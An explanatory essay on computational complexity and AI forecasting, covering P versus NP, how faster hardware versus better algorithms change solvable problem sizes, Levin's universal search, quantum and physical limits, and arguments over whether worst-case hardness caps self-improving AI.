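# Could advanced AI make an exponential leap in problem-solving, and what would a tenfold speedup do to technological progress?

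## Growth rates, constant factors and the two questions

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much work a computer has to do to solve a problem and how that work grows as the problem gets larger. It is relevant to AI forecasts because many people expect a much more capable AI to make an "exponential leap" by solving problems that no present computer can solve and advancing science and technology many times faster than human researchers do. These expectations are separate. Whether an AI could solve such problems depends largely on which algorithms exist and whether anyone can find them. How much faster research would go depends on how much of it consists of thinking and what the rest has to wait for.

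### How work grows with the size of a problem

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns an input into an answer. Computer scientists use the word "problem" for an infinite family of inputs, such as all mazes or all lists, and call a single maze an "instance". The size of an instance, usually written n, measures how much someone would have to write down to describe it. For a maze, n could be a count of its corridors. *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, Aaronson's draft of a 2008 magazine article, explains these terms for lay readers.

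An algorithm's growth rate is how its number of steps rises with n, ignoring fixed multipliers. Algorithms that take 3n² and 300n² steps have the same growth rate, although the second is always a hundred times slower. Theorists ignore the multiplier because it depends on the programming language and the machine, whereas the broad type of growth hardly does. A program that runs in polynomial time under Windows also runs in polynomial time on a Mac, using an emulator if necessary. Aaronson adds that quantum computers attract so much interest because they seem to break this equivalence.

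An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n (times a constant). It runs in exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a fixed factor whenever n goes up by one, as 2^n does. UBC's *Understanding Time Complexity*, a course page, reproduces a comparison from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability*, in which every step takes a microsecond. At size 10, an n³ algorithm and a 2^n algorithm both finish in about a thousandth of a second. At size 40, the n³ algorithm needs 0.064 seconds and the 2^n algorithm needs 12.7 days. At size 60, they need 0.216 seconds and 366 centuries. Computer scientists therefore treat "polynomial" as a rough synonym for "efficient", though Aaronson admits this convention would look strained for an algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps.

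These growth rates normally describe the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. An algorithm counts as polynomial only if it stays within a polynomial bound on every input. An algorithm with an exponential worst case may or may not be slow on the inputs people encounter in practice.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. It includes sorting and multiplication, and also some problems that look hopeless at first, such as deciding whether a large number is prime. Trying every possible divisor of a thousand-digit number would take far too long, but in the 1970s Solovay and Strassen, and independently Rabin, found tests whose time grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, with a tiny chance of error. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena later gave a polynomial-time test that is always right.

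NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has settled whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick way of finding them. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

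The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, with at most three variables in a condition, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions at once. Here is a small one:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y or z)

The first three conditions are an example from Aaronson, and they force x and y both to be true. The fourth then forces z to be true, so exactly one of the eight possible assignments works, and anyone can confirm it by checking each condition. If we add a fifth condition, (not x or not y or not z), no assignment satisfies all five. With three variables, this is easy to verify by checking all eight cases. But trying every assignment for n variables takes 2^n attempts, and nobody knows a way to give a short proof of unsatisfiability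 for every unsatisfiable formula.

The same asymmetry appears in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the route in March 2003. In May 2004, other researchers proved that no shorter one existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. They solved one very large instance but did not find an algorithm that is fast on all instances.

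3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Cook, Karp and Levin established this theory in the early 1970s by showing how to translate instances of one problem into instances of another. The translation can make the input larger. With a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, the other problems would still be solvable in polynomial time, but a smaller improvement in 3-SAT need not carry over to them, as Lance Fortnow points out in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch.

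If P ≠ NP, then 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one much faster than 2^n, such as one that takes 2^(√n) steps. At n = 100, that is about a thousand steps, compared with a million for n³. At n = 10,000, it is about 10³⁰, compared with 10¹² for n³. This running time is subexponential, meaning that it grows more slowly than c^n for every fixed c above 1, but it eventually overtakes every polynomial.

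The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would rule out this middle ground for 3-SAT. It holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, which would make ETH false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats it as false, but an independent examination that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to run was still going on in November.

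### What a machine ten times faster buys

Suppose a computer can solve a problem of size n in an hour, and its owner replaces it with one ten times faster. The new machine solves the same problem in six minutes. This tenfold gain on a fixed problem holds for any algorithm, so a computation that took 366 centuries would take 36.6 centuries. The algorithm's growth rate determines how much larger a problem the new machine can solve in an hour.

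The calculation is short. The new machine can do ten times as many steps. If the algorithm takes n² steps, the new size m satisfies m² = 10n², so m is √10, or about 3.16, times n. For n³ the factor is the cube root of ten, about 2.15. If the algorithm takes 2^n steps, then 2^m = 10 × 2^n, and therefore m = n + log₂10, which is n plus about 3.3. OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the tenfold case, and the UBC page has Garey and Johnson's figures for machines 100 and 1,000 times faster. (The page prints 4.46 for n³ in the hundredfold column, but the cube root of 100 is 4.64.)

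| Steps the algorithm takes | Largest size in the same time, machine 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 × n | 100 × n | 1,000 × n |
| n² | 3.16 × n | 10 × n | 31.6 × n |
| n³ | 2.15 × n | 4.64 × n | 10 × n |
| n⁵ | 1.58 × n | 2.51 × n | 3.98 × n |
| 2^n | n + 3.3 | n + 6.6 | n + 10 |
| 3^n | n + 2.1 | n + 4.2 | n + 6.3 |

The faster machine multiplies the problem size it can handle in the polynomial rows, but in the exponential rows it adds the same few units however large n was. A program that takes 2^n steps and could handle size 1,000 in an hour would handle size 1,003 on the new machine. A constant factor in the number of steps doesn't change these gains, so an algorithm that takes 2n² steps gains the same factor of 3.16 as one that takes n².

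Unlike a faster machine, a better algorithm can give an improvement that grows with the size of the problem. OpenDSA compares an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. At n = 1,024, the first takes 1,048,576 steps and the second 10,240, an improvement of about a hundredfold. At n of about a million, the improvement is more than fifty-thousandfold. Even when the running time remains exponential, a better algorithm can help more than faster hardware. In the Subset Sum problem, the task is to determine whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Trying every selection from n numbers takes about 2^n steps, while the best known algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2), so they can handle lists about twice as long in the same time. Going from 50 numbers to 100 by brute force would require a computer about a million billion times faster.

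A better growth rate does not help at every size, though. If the new algorithm has a large multiplier, it may win only above some crossover point. An n log n algorithm that does ten times as much work per step beats the n² algorithm only when n is greater than 58, a crossover so low that it hardly matters in practice. Other crossover points are too high to reach. Majdoddin (2026) estimates one in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with the help of Anthropic's own Claude models. Even an improved version of that algorithm, by this estimate, would beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT only for formulas with more than 2^(8.6 billion) variables, which no computer could store.

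### Three meanings of "exponential leap"

In the strict sense, an exponential leap is a new algorithm with a much better growth rate, such as a polynomial-time method for a problem that previously took exponential time. Its advantage over the old method grows without limit as the input gets larger.

People also use "exponential leap" for a very large constant-factor speedup. A machine may do the same steps a thousand or a million times faster, which would be revolutionary for many purposes. But a millionfold speedup lets a 2^n search handle only about 20 more variables in the same time.

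A third usage refers to the calendar: some capability, such as the speed of computers or the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, doubles at regular intervals. Here the exponent counts years, and n does not come into it. The two kinds of exponential can cancel each other out. If computers doubled in speed every year, a 2^n algorithm would gain one unit of size per year. After ten years the machines would be 1,024 times faster and the largest solvable problem would be ten units larger. (An n² algorithm would by then handle problems 32 times larger, so steady doubling is worth a lot where the growth rate is already good.)

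An AI that runs a known algorithm faster reduces the running time only by a constant factor. The algorithm determines how many steps a given input takes, however intelligent the AI running it is. Better hardware shortens each step, and a thousand copies of the AI working in parallel can at best divide the time by a thousand. The AI can change the growth rate only by finding a different algorithm.

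### The two questions

One question, then, is whether advanced AI can find algorithms with better growth rates for important problems, if such algorithms exist. One such algorithm could transform mathematics. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether there was a general method for finding a proof of length n in a number of steps that grew only as n or n². If so, he wrote, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions.

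Some of the evidence on this question consists of mathematical results that AI models produced in 2026, several of which come with a proof in the formal language Lean. If Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts one, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms the file relies on. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the claim in the accompanying paper. The proof also may not cover the whole paper. For example, Fortnow notes in his post that OpenAI's Lean proof for its 3-SAT algorithm gives a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does.

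The other question is how a constant factor would affect the pace of research if no growth rate changed. A convenient measure is the progress multiplier, which is the progress a field makes in a calendar year with AI divided by the progress it would have made in that year without it. With a multiplier of ten, a field would make a decade's worth of progress in a year. An AI that thinks ten times faster than a human researcher does not necessarily produce a multiplier of ten, because the parts of a project that stay at their old speed limit the speedup of the whole (Amdahl's law). Any figure for the multiplier also depends on an estimate of how much progress the field would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

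## Limits that theorems and physics set for any computer

An AI can find a faster algorithm only if one exists. Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no faster algorithm, and their proofs apply to every possible program, including ones that no human could write or understand. But these proofs cover fewer problems than people tend to assume. For example, it is still only a conjecture that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.

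### Problems that defeat every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and runs H to check whether P stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "loops". When D receives its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

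Some unsolved questions in mathematics are cases of this "halting problem." For example, it is easy to write a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can tell whether any given program stops, but it doesn't prevent an AI from settling this case or a great many others.

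In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states roughly that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. One case of the proof uses a program D that takes the text of another program P, n characters long, and runs P on that text for up to 2^n steps. If P answers "no" within that time, D answers "yes". Otherwise, D answers "no". Simulating P adds some overhead, but for long texts D still finishes within 3^n steps.

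Suppose a program F always gives the same answers as D but takes only n¹⁰⁰ steps. When n is above about 1,000, n¹⁰⁰ is smaller than 2^n, so we pad F with meaningless comments until its text is longer than that and give the padded text to D. F finishes within 2^n steps, and D returns the opposite of F's answer. This contradicts the assumption that they always agree, so F cannot exist. The same argument rules out any program that matches D and takes fewer than 2^n steps on long inputs, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

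D's problem is artificial, but some natural problems are as hard as anything that exponential time can solve. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that one of them is deciding who wins from a given position in chess generalised to n-by-n boards. This problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem does not apply to ordinary chess, which is a single finite game. The clocked argument gives no such result for 3-SAT. D contradicts every fast program by design, and nobody has found a way to make 3-SAT formulas do the same.

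### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a program that solves a large class of search problems, those in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as finding an assignment that satisfies a 3-SAT formula. No other program's running time grows more slowly as the problems get larger. Levin's program runs every possible program in parallel and checks their outputs, so it requires no insight into the problem.

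There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal shares of the time. Levin solved this by giving shorter programs larger shares. Each program is a string of bits, in a format where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program L bits long gets 1/2^L of the time, and the format ensures that the shares add up to at most one.

The search runs in phases. In phase k, it runs every program of up to k bits, and a program of L bits gets 2^(k−L) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. Whenever a program outputs a candidate, the search checks it, counts the checking toward that program's step limit, and stops if the candidate is right. Each phase takes at most 2^k steps, and the next phase doubles each program's limit.

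Suppose the best program for the task has length L and needs t steps, including the check. The search succeeds no later than the first phase that allows this program t steps. The phases through that one take fewer than 4 × 2^L × t steps in total, apart from some overhead for switching between programs. The factor 2^L depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so the universal search matches the growth rate of the best program without anyone having to know which program that is.

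If 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, then the universal search, known since 1973, already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. (On a formula that has none, the search never stops, because no candidate passes the check.) But the constant factor can be enormous. If the shortest good algorithm takes 1,000 bits to write down, only 125 characters of text, the universal search is about 4 × 10³⁰¹ times slower than that algorithm.

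For this class of problems, an intelligent machine that writes down the right program directly can therefore save at most a constant factor over Levin's search, however intelligent it is. But nobody solves problems with Levin's search. A new program can still have a far better growth rate than the algorithms people do use, and no computing resource could make up for a constant of 10³⁰¹. Intelligence also helps when it only narrows the search, because the argument works for any way of dividing the time among programs, as long as the shares add up to at most one. If an AI judges which programs look promising and gives the right one a millionth of the time, the search takes about a million times as long as that program, instead of 10³⁰¹ times as long.

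Marcus Hutter extended the idea in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) to problems whose answers may be hard to check. The user has to supply a correct program, which may be very slow. Hutter's algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching all formal proofs for ones showing that another program always gives the same answers and stays within a stated time bound. It spends another tenth computing those bounds for the given input and the remaining 80 percent running the program with the best bound found so far. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the bound for the best such program.

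The result covers only fast programs whose correctness and time bound can be proved in the chosen formal system, and the bound itself must be quick to compute. The algorithm still has to search for the proof once, and the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with the proof's length. For a proof of 10,000 bits, the search takes on the order of 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps. A mathematician, human or artificial, who finds the proof by thinking avoids this search.

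### What quantum computers add

Levin's bound compares programs on the same kind of machine. A quantum computer is a different kind, and describing the state of one with n quantum bits takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes. Aaronson explains in his 2005 survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that measuring the machine reveals only one candidate solution, with a probability that depends on its amplitude. Many popular articles overlook this when they conclude that the machine can try all 2^n solutions at once. To make a right answer likely, the algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and it is not obvious how to do this for a given problem.

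In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that turns factoring into the problem of finding a period. To factor 15, for example, the algorithm can use the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 15. These are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, with period 4. Raising 2 to half that period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4, which are 3 and 5, are the factors. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is usually far too long to find by listing remainders, but on a quantum computer the amplitudes can reinforce each other at values that reveal it. Shor's algorithm takes a polynomial number of operations, while every published classical method takes more. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, and few researchers believe that factoring is NP-complete.

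The gain is much smaller for search without any such pattern. Lov Grover's algorithm finds one marked item among N in about √N queries, so searching a million items takes on the order of a thousand queries. For the 2^n possible assignments of a 3-SAT formula with n variables, it needs about 2^(n/2) steps, which is still exponential.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani had already proved that no quantum algorithm can do better if it treats the list as a black box. Their proof starts with a list of N items, none of them marked, and adds up the probability that the algorithm puts on each item at each query. Over T queries the total is T, so some item receives at most T/N. Marking that item changes the final state by at most about T/√N, because quantum mechanics is linear and the effects of the change can only add up from query to query. If T is much smaller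 than √N, the final state is almost the same as before, and the algorithm can't detect that anything is marked.

An algorithm can read and use the conditions in a 3-SAT formula, which it could not do with a black box, so a better quantum method may be possible. Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed the adiabatic algorithm, which starts a physical system in an easily prepared lowest-energy state and slowly changes the system until its lowest-energy state encodes the solution. They reported encouraging numerical results on another NP-complete problem, for sizes up to about 20. According to Aaronson's survey, other researchers then constructed 3-SAT instances on which the method takes exponential time, and Ben Reichardt constructed instances on which it takes polynomial time while a standard classical method takes exponential time. So quantum algorithms can exploit some structure in NP-complete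 problems, but nobody has found a fast general method or proved that none exists.

Quantum computers are still limited. In his August 2026 blog post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson wrote that they clearly outperform classical computers at some tasks, but that scalable fault tolerance, which long computations such as Shor's algorithm require, was still in the future.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

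Shor's algorithm gets its advantage from periodic inputs, which are rare. For years researchers suspected that a large quantum advantage always needs special structure like this. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made the idea precise for the query model, which counts how many times an algorithm looks at its input. They conjectured a property of polynomials that would imply that, for yes-or-no questions, a classical algorithm can imitate any quantum algorithm on most inputs with only polynomially more queries.

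If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. According to the conjecture, a low-degree polynomial with values between 0 and 1 that varies appreciably must have at least one bit with substantial influence. (In a majority vote among many bits, no single bit matters much, but the polynomial that computes the vote has a high degree.) The classical algorithm queries the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats with the simpler polynomial that results until the polynomial's value hardly varies.

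Earlier lower bounds on the largest influence shrank exponentially with the degree. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives one that shrinks only polynomially. If the degree is d and the variance is at least ε, some bit has influence at least (ε/d)⁷. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, a classical algorithm can then estimate its probability of answering "yes" to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, with at most (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries. For ten quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1, this bound is about 7 × 10³⁴, more bits than anyone could store. The theorem limits how fast the number of classical queries must grow with T, so quantum computers could still have a practical advantage at ordinary problem sizes.

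David Turturean, who works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), credits the mathematics to AI. He chose the problem and built the research system, in which copies of an unreleased Anthropic model proposed, combined and tested ideas. The model also drafted the paper. PSI announced the proof on 6 November. The company says the system had a complete version on its third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

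A claim like this calls for caution. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the same conjecture, but they later withdrew it. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that the proof seemed approachable and clear at first sight.

The new proof has passed more tests. Lean's kernel has accepted a formal version of the main theorem, and Infobae reports that two independent Lean implementations repeated the check. Infobae adds that one of the paper's theorems relies on a result by other authors that nobody had formalised, and that readers must still compare the formal statement with the original conjecture. As of 7 November, no journal had reviewed the paper.

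Specialists have since worked through the argument. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) rewrote it for experts, with weaker exponents, in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They had some help from Anthropic's public models and received no payment from either company. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) derived the conjecture by another route in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had spent four months on that route with ChatGPT but lacked an inequality, which they found in Turturean's paper and then proved again. Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which draws on TechCrunch. A fatal error now seems unlikely, although no journal has yet reached a decision on the proof.

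The result is narrower than some headlines suggested. It applies to the number of queries, not total running time, and it doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose inputs are among the rare structured ones. It also doesn't hold for search problems. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem from Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry that a quantum algorithm solves with polynomially many queries to a random function, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many.

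### Energy and speed

Physics also limits how many steps a machine can carry out. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which hardly matters for a single operation but does matter for exponential searches. The Sun's output for a year, about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules, could power about 4 × 10⁵⁴ erasures at room temperature. If each attempt erases one bit, this is enough to try every assignment of about 181 yes/no variables.

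Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can in principle carry out any computation reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results. Reversible computing does not avoid the speed limit that Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinguishable states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that devoted all of its energy, mc², to computing would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its material would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so this figure is only a theoretical upper limit.

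In a year, that one-kilogram machine would carry out about 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ operations. At one operation per attempt, it could try every assignment of 193 true-or-false variables. A thousand such machines could do the same for 203 variables. Even if every operation were a step of Grover's search, a single machine could search the assignments of about 386 variables. A better classical algorithm would help more. The best methods for 3-SAT from before 2026 take roughly 1.31^n steps in the worst case for n variables, so the machine could solve problems with about 500 variables in a year.

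Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that physical limits exist but argues that they may be too distant to affect a self-improving AI. This is reasonable for most tasks, because Lloyd's ceiling is far above present hardware, but wrong for brute-force search, which reaches the ceiling at fewer than 200 variables. He also suggests that switching to another kind of computer, such as a quantum one, avoids most of the limits from complexity theory. This claim fails for black-box search because of the square-root bound.

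### Is intractability a law of nature?

In a 2005 survey, Aaronson examined whether some other physical process could solve NP-complete problems quickly even if classical and known quantum algorithms cannot. He considered proposals ranging from soap bubbles to time travel and concluded that none was likely to work. He suggested that the intractability of NP-complete problems might eventually have the same status as the second law of thermodynamics or the impossibility of sending signals faster than light.

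Some people have seriously proposed using soap bubbles to solve NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as the NP-complete ones). A soap film between pegs settles into a low-energy shape, and the lowest-energy shape is the shortest network that connects the pegs, which is NP-hard to find. Aaronson tested the idea with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. He usually got the shortest network with three or four pegs, but often got a longer one with more pegs, and dipping the same pegs twice could give different results. The film can get stuck in a local minimum, as a rock can stay in a mountain crevice although there is lower ground beyond the ridge. He suspects that other schemes that rely on a system finding its lowest-energy state get stuck in the same way.

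Aaronson's case rests partly on such failures. Proposals tend to stop looking good once someone counts all the resources they need, including energy, precision and waiting time. Physicists could also use his principle to judge theories. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear, a quantum computer could in general solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Someone who accepts Aaronson's principle would treat this as evidence against nonlinear theories, much as an engineer rejects a perpetual-motion machine before finding the faulty part. The broader claim that complexity depends on physics is less controversial. Anand Natarajan told Quanta Magazine (2020) that choosing quantum over classical physics gives a different complexity theory.

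One objection to the principle is that it presupposes P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an ordinary laptop running the right program would violate it. Another is that experiments can't support it the way they support the second law of thermodynamics, because it concerns how running time grows as problems become arbitrarily large, and every experiment stops at some finite size. Farhi's tests, for example, stopped at size 20.

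Shor's algorithm is also a reason for some caution about such limits. Before 1994, many theorists believed that no physical device could beat a conventional computer by more than a polynomial factor, and the algorithm made that much harder to believe. Aaronson's principle has survived two further decades of work on quantum algorithms, so it is probably right, but it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 would be compatible with it even if every detail is right.

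## Does worst-case hardness limit what an intelligent machine can do?

If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, no machine can solve every instance of them quickly, however intelligent it is. Several writers have concluded that this limits machine intelligence, or at least how fast it can grow. Whether it does depends on how often useful work requires exact answers to the hardest instances.

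### The argument from complexity

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made one version of the argument in 2014, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Vernor Vinge had predicted that an AI more intelligent than people would build an even better one in less time, and so on, until each step took a tiny fraction of a second. Naam objects that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. He takes chemistry as his example. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but an exact solution of the equations is still out of reach for anything with more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, the number of steps grows with the square of the problem's size.

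The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected AI to overtake people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his six reasons was that even exponential improvement in performance can't keep up with algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially. He conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, which usually work but come with no guarantee, but he argued that heuristics have limits too.

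In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) applies complexity theory to software that rewrites itself. He thinks the problem of creating such software is probably NP-complete. He also claims that if P ≠ NP, some kinds of problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

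The most recent version is by Keith Adams, an engineer who was at Facebook when it started its AI laboratory. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that people who fear superintelligence reason from "intelligence", a word with no technical definition. Hardness has a technical definition that applies to every possible solver. He concludes that any AI, like us, is surrounded by hard problems, and that people who want to restrain AI should base the restraints on such problems.

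None of these writers sets out every step. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the gaps before attacking the result. Slightly condensed, his reconstruction is:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
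4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.

Conclusion: AI will have only small long-term consequences.

This conclusion is stronger than anything Walsh or Naam defends. Naam thought human-level digital minds would be "a big deal", and Walsh expected large effects on work and war. They argued only against runaway growth, so refuting the reconstruction doesn't automatically refute them.

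### Naam's self-improving AI

In his own argument against runaway growth, Naam assumes that designing intelligence is an N² problem and that a human team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. That AI could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The successor could add only another 19 percent, and intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI.

His figures follow if designing an AI of intelligence J takes work proportional to J², and each AI works for as long as the human team did and starts from scratch. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the first AI does twice the work the team did, so its successor's intelligence is √2 times its own, or about 2.83. Intelligence levels off at 4, where an AI has just enough time to design its equal.

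The ceiling depends on the assumption that each AI starts from scratch. If each AI instead adds its work to what its predecessors have already done, the same N² difficulty produces steady growth with no ceiling:

| Generation | Intelligence if each AI starts from scratch | Intelligence if each AI builds on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
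| 10 | 3.99 | 17.8 |

The second column of results isn't an explosion either, since each generation adds a little under 2 units. So Naam is right that N² difficulty stops a runaway in this model, but wrong that it stops progress. His ceiling is also very sensitive to the exponent. With a difficulty of N^1.1, even AIs that start from scratch would end up about a thousand times as intelligent as the first one. Naam got N² by analogy with chemistry, but nobody knows the exponent, or whether intelligence has a scale that would make an exponent meaningful.

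Gwern objects that Naam holds the computing budget fixed, when an AI could acquire more hardware. He also asks why an AI would design a less intelligent successor when it could copy itself. The second objection applies only to an older wording, since corrected, in which Naam described the new AI as "only 70% as intelligent" as its designer.

### Approximate answers and typical inputs

Gwern argues most convincingly against the first two premises. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out only an algorithm that is fast, exact and fully general at once. Giving up exactness or generality changes the problem, and the new problem may be easy.

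SAT solvers, which look for assignments that satisfy a formula, give up the guarantee of speed on every input. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software. The standard method guesses a value for one variable and works out what the guess forces. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a new condition that rules out the guesses responsible. Take again the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y or z)

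If the solver guesses that x is false, the first condition forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the solver records that x must be true. The third condition then forces y to be true, the fourth forces z to be true, and the solver finishes after one wrong guess.

In a large formula, one recorded condition can rule out an astronomical number of assignments. Gwern quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for a planning program that translates its tasks into SAT. One formula, from a benchmark about satellites, had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits. Not counting translation time, the program found a solution in 14.5 seconds and never had to take back a guess. This contradicts the premise that agents can solve NP-hard tasks only when the tasks are small. Researchers still cannot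 fully explain why so many large industrial formulas are easy to solve.

A program can find very good routes for the travelling salesman problem without guaranteeing that they are the shortest. Helsgaun's program, which found the Swedish tour, starts with some route and keeps exchanging a few of its links for others whenever this makes the route shorter. It does not prove that the result is the best possible, but a driver could have used the Swedish tour during the 14 months before other researchers proved it optimal. Gwern cites a larger example, a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the optimum.

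Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of a hard problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes to compare. Finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models that place the chain on a grid. But in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. It had learned from the structures of well over 100,000 proteins and from comparisons between related sequences.

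Biologists mostly needed the shapes of natural proteins, and AlphaFold 2 predicted them without solving the NP-hard problem for every conceivable chain. Most natural proteins are unusually easy instances of the problem. They fold reliably within seconds or minutes because evolution has weeded out chains that get stuck. The program is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no fixed shape to predict.

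In all three cases, a partial success is useful. A slightly worse tour is still good, and a rough model of a protein gives a rough idea of its shape. A commenter in the online discussion *Proteins are finite in length* contrasts this with a secure hash, a function designed so that a nearly correct guess at the input reveals nothing about how close it is. If proteins folded like a secure hash, approximate models would be useless, but the commenter considers this very unlikely.

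These cases also contradict Yampolskiy's claim that better approximate solutions come from hardware and not from intelligence. Researchers had fast computers before AlphaFold 2, and it was largely the method that changed in 2020. Walsh's reply that heuristics have limits too is correct, since for some problems even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard. But this too is a worst-case result, so it doesn't tell us how well a heuristic will do on the inputs that people have.

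Another of Gwern's replies to the first premise is that an agent can often change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way does not need better vision if someone paints white lines on the floor for it to follow. A self-driving car can carry a laser scanner that would only distract a human driver. This works when the agent or its owner controls the surroundings, but not when an opponent sets the problem, because the opponent can keep it hard.

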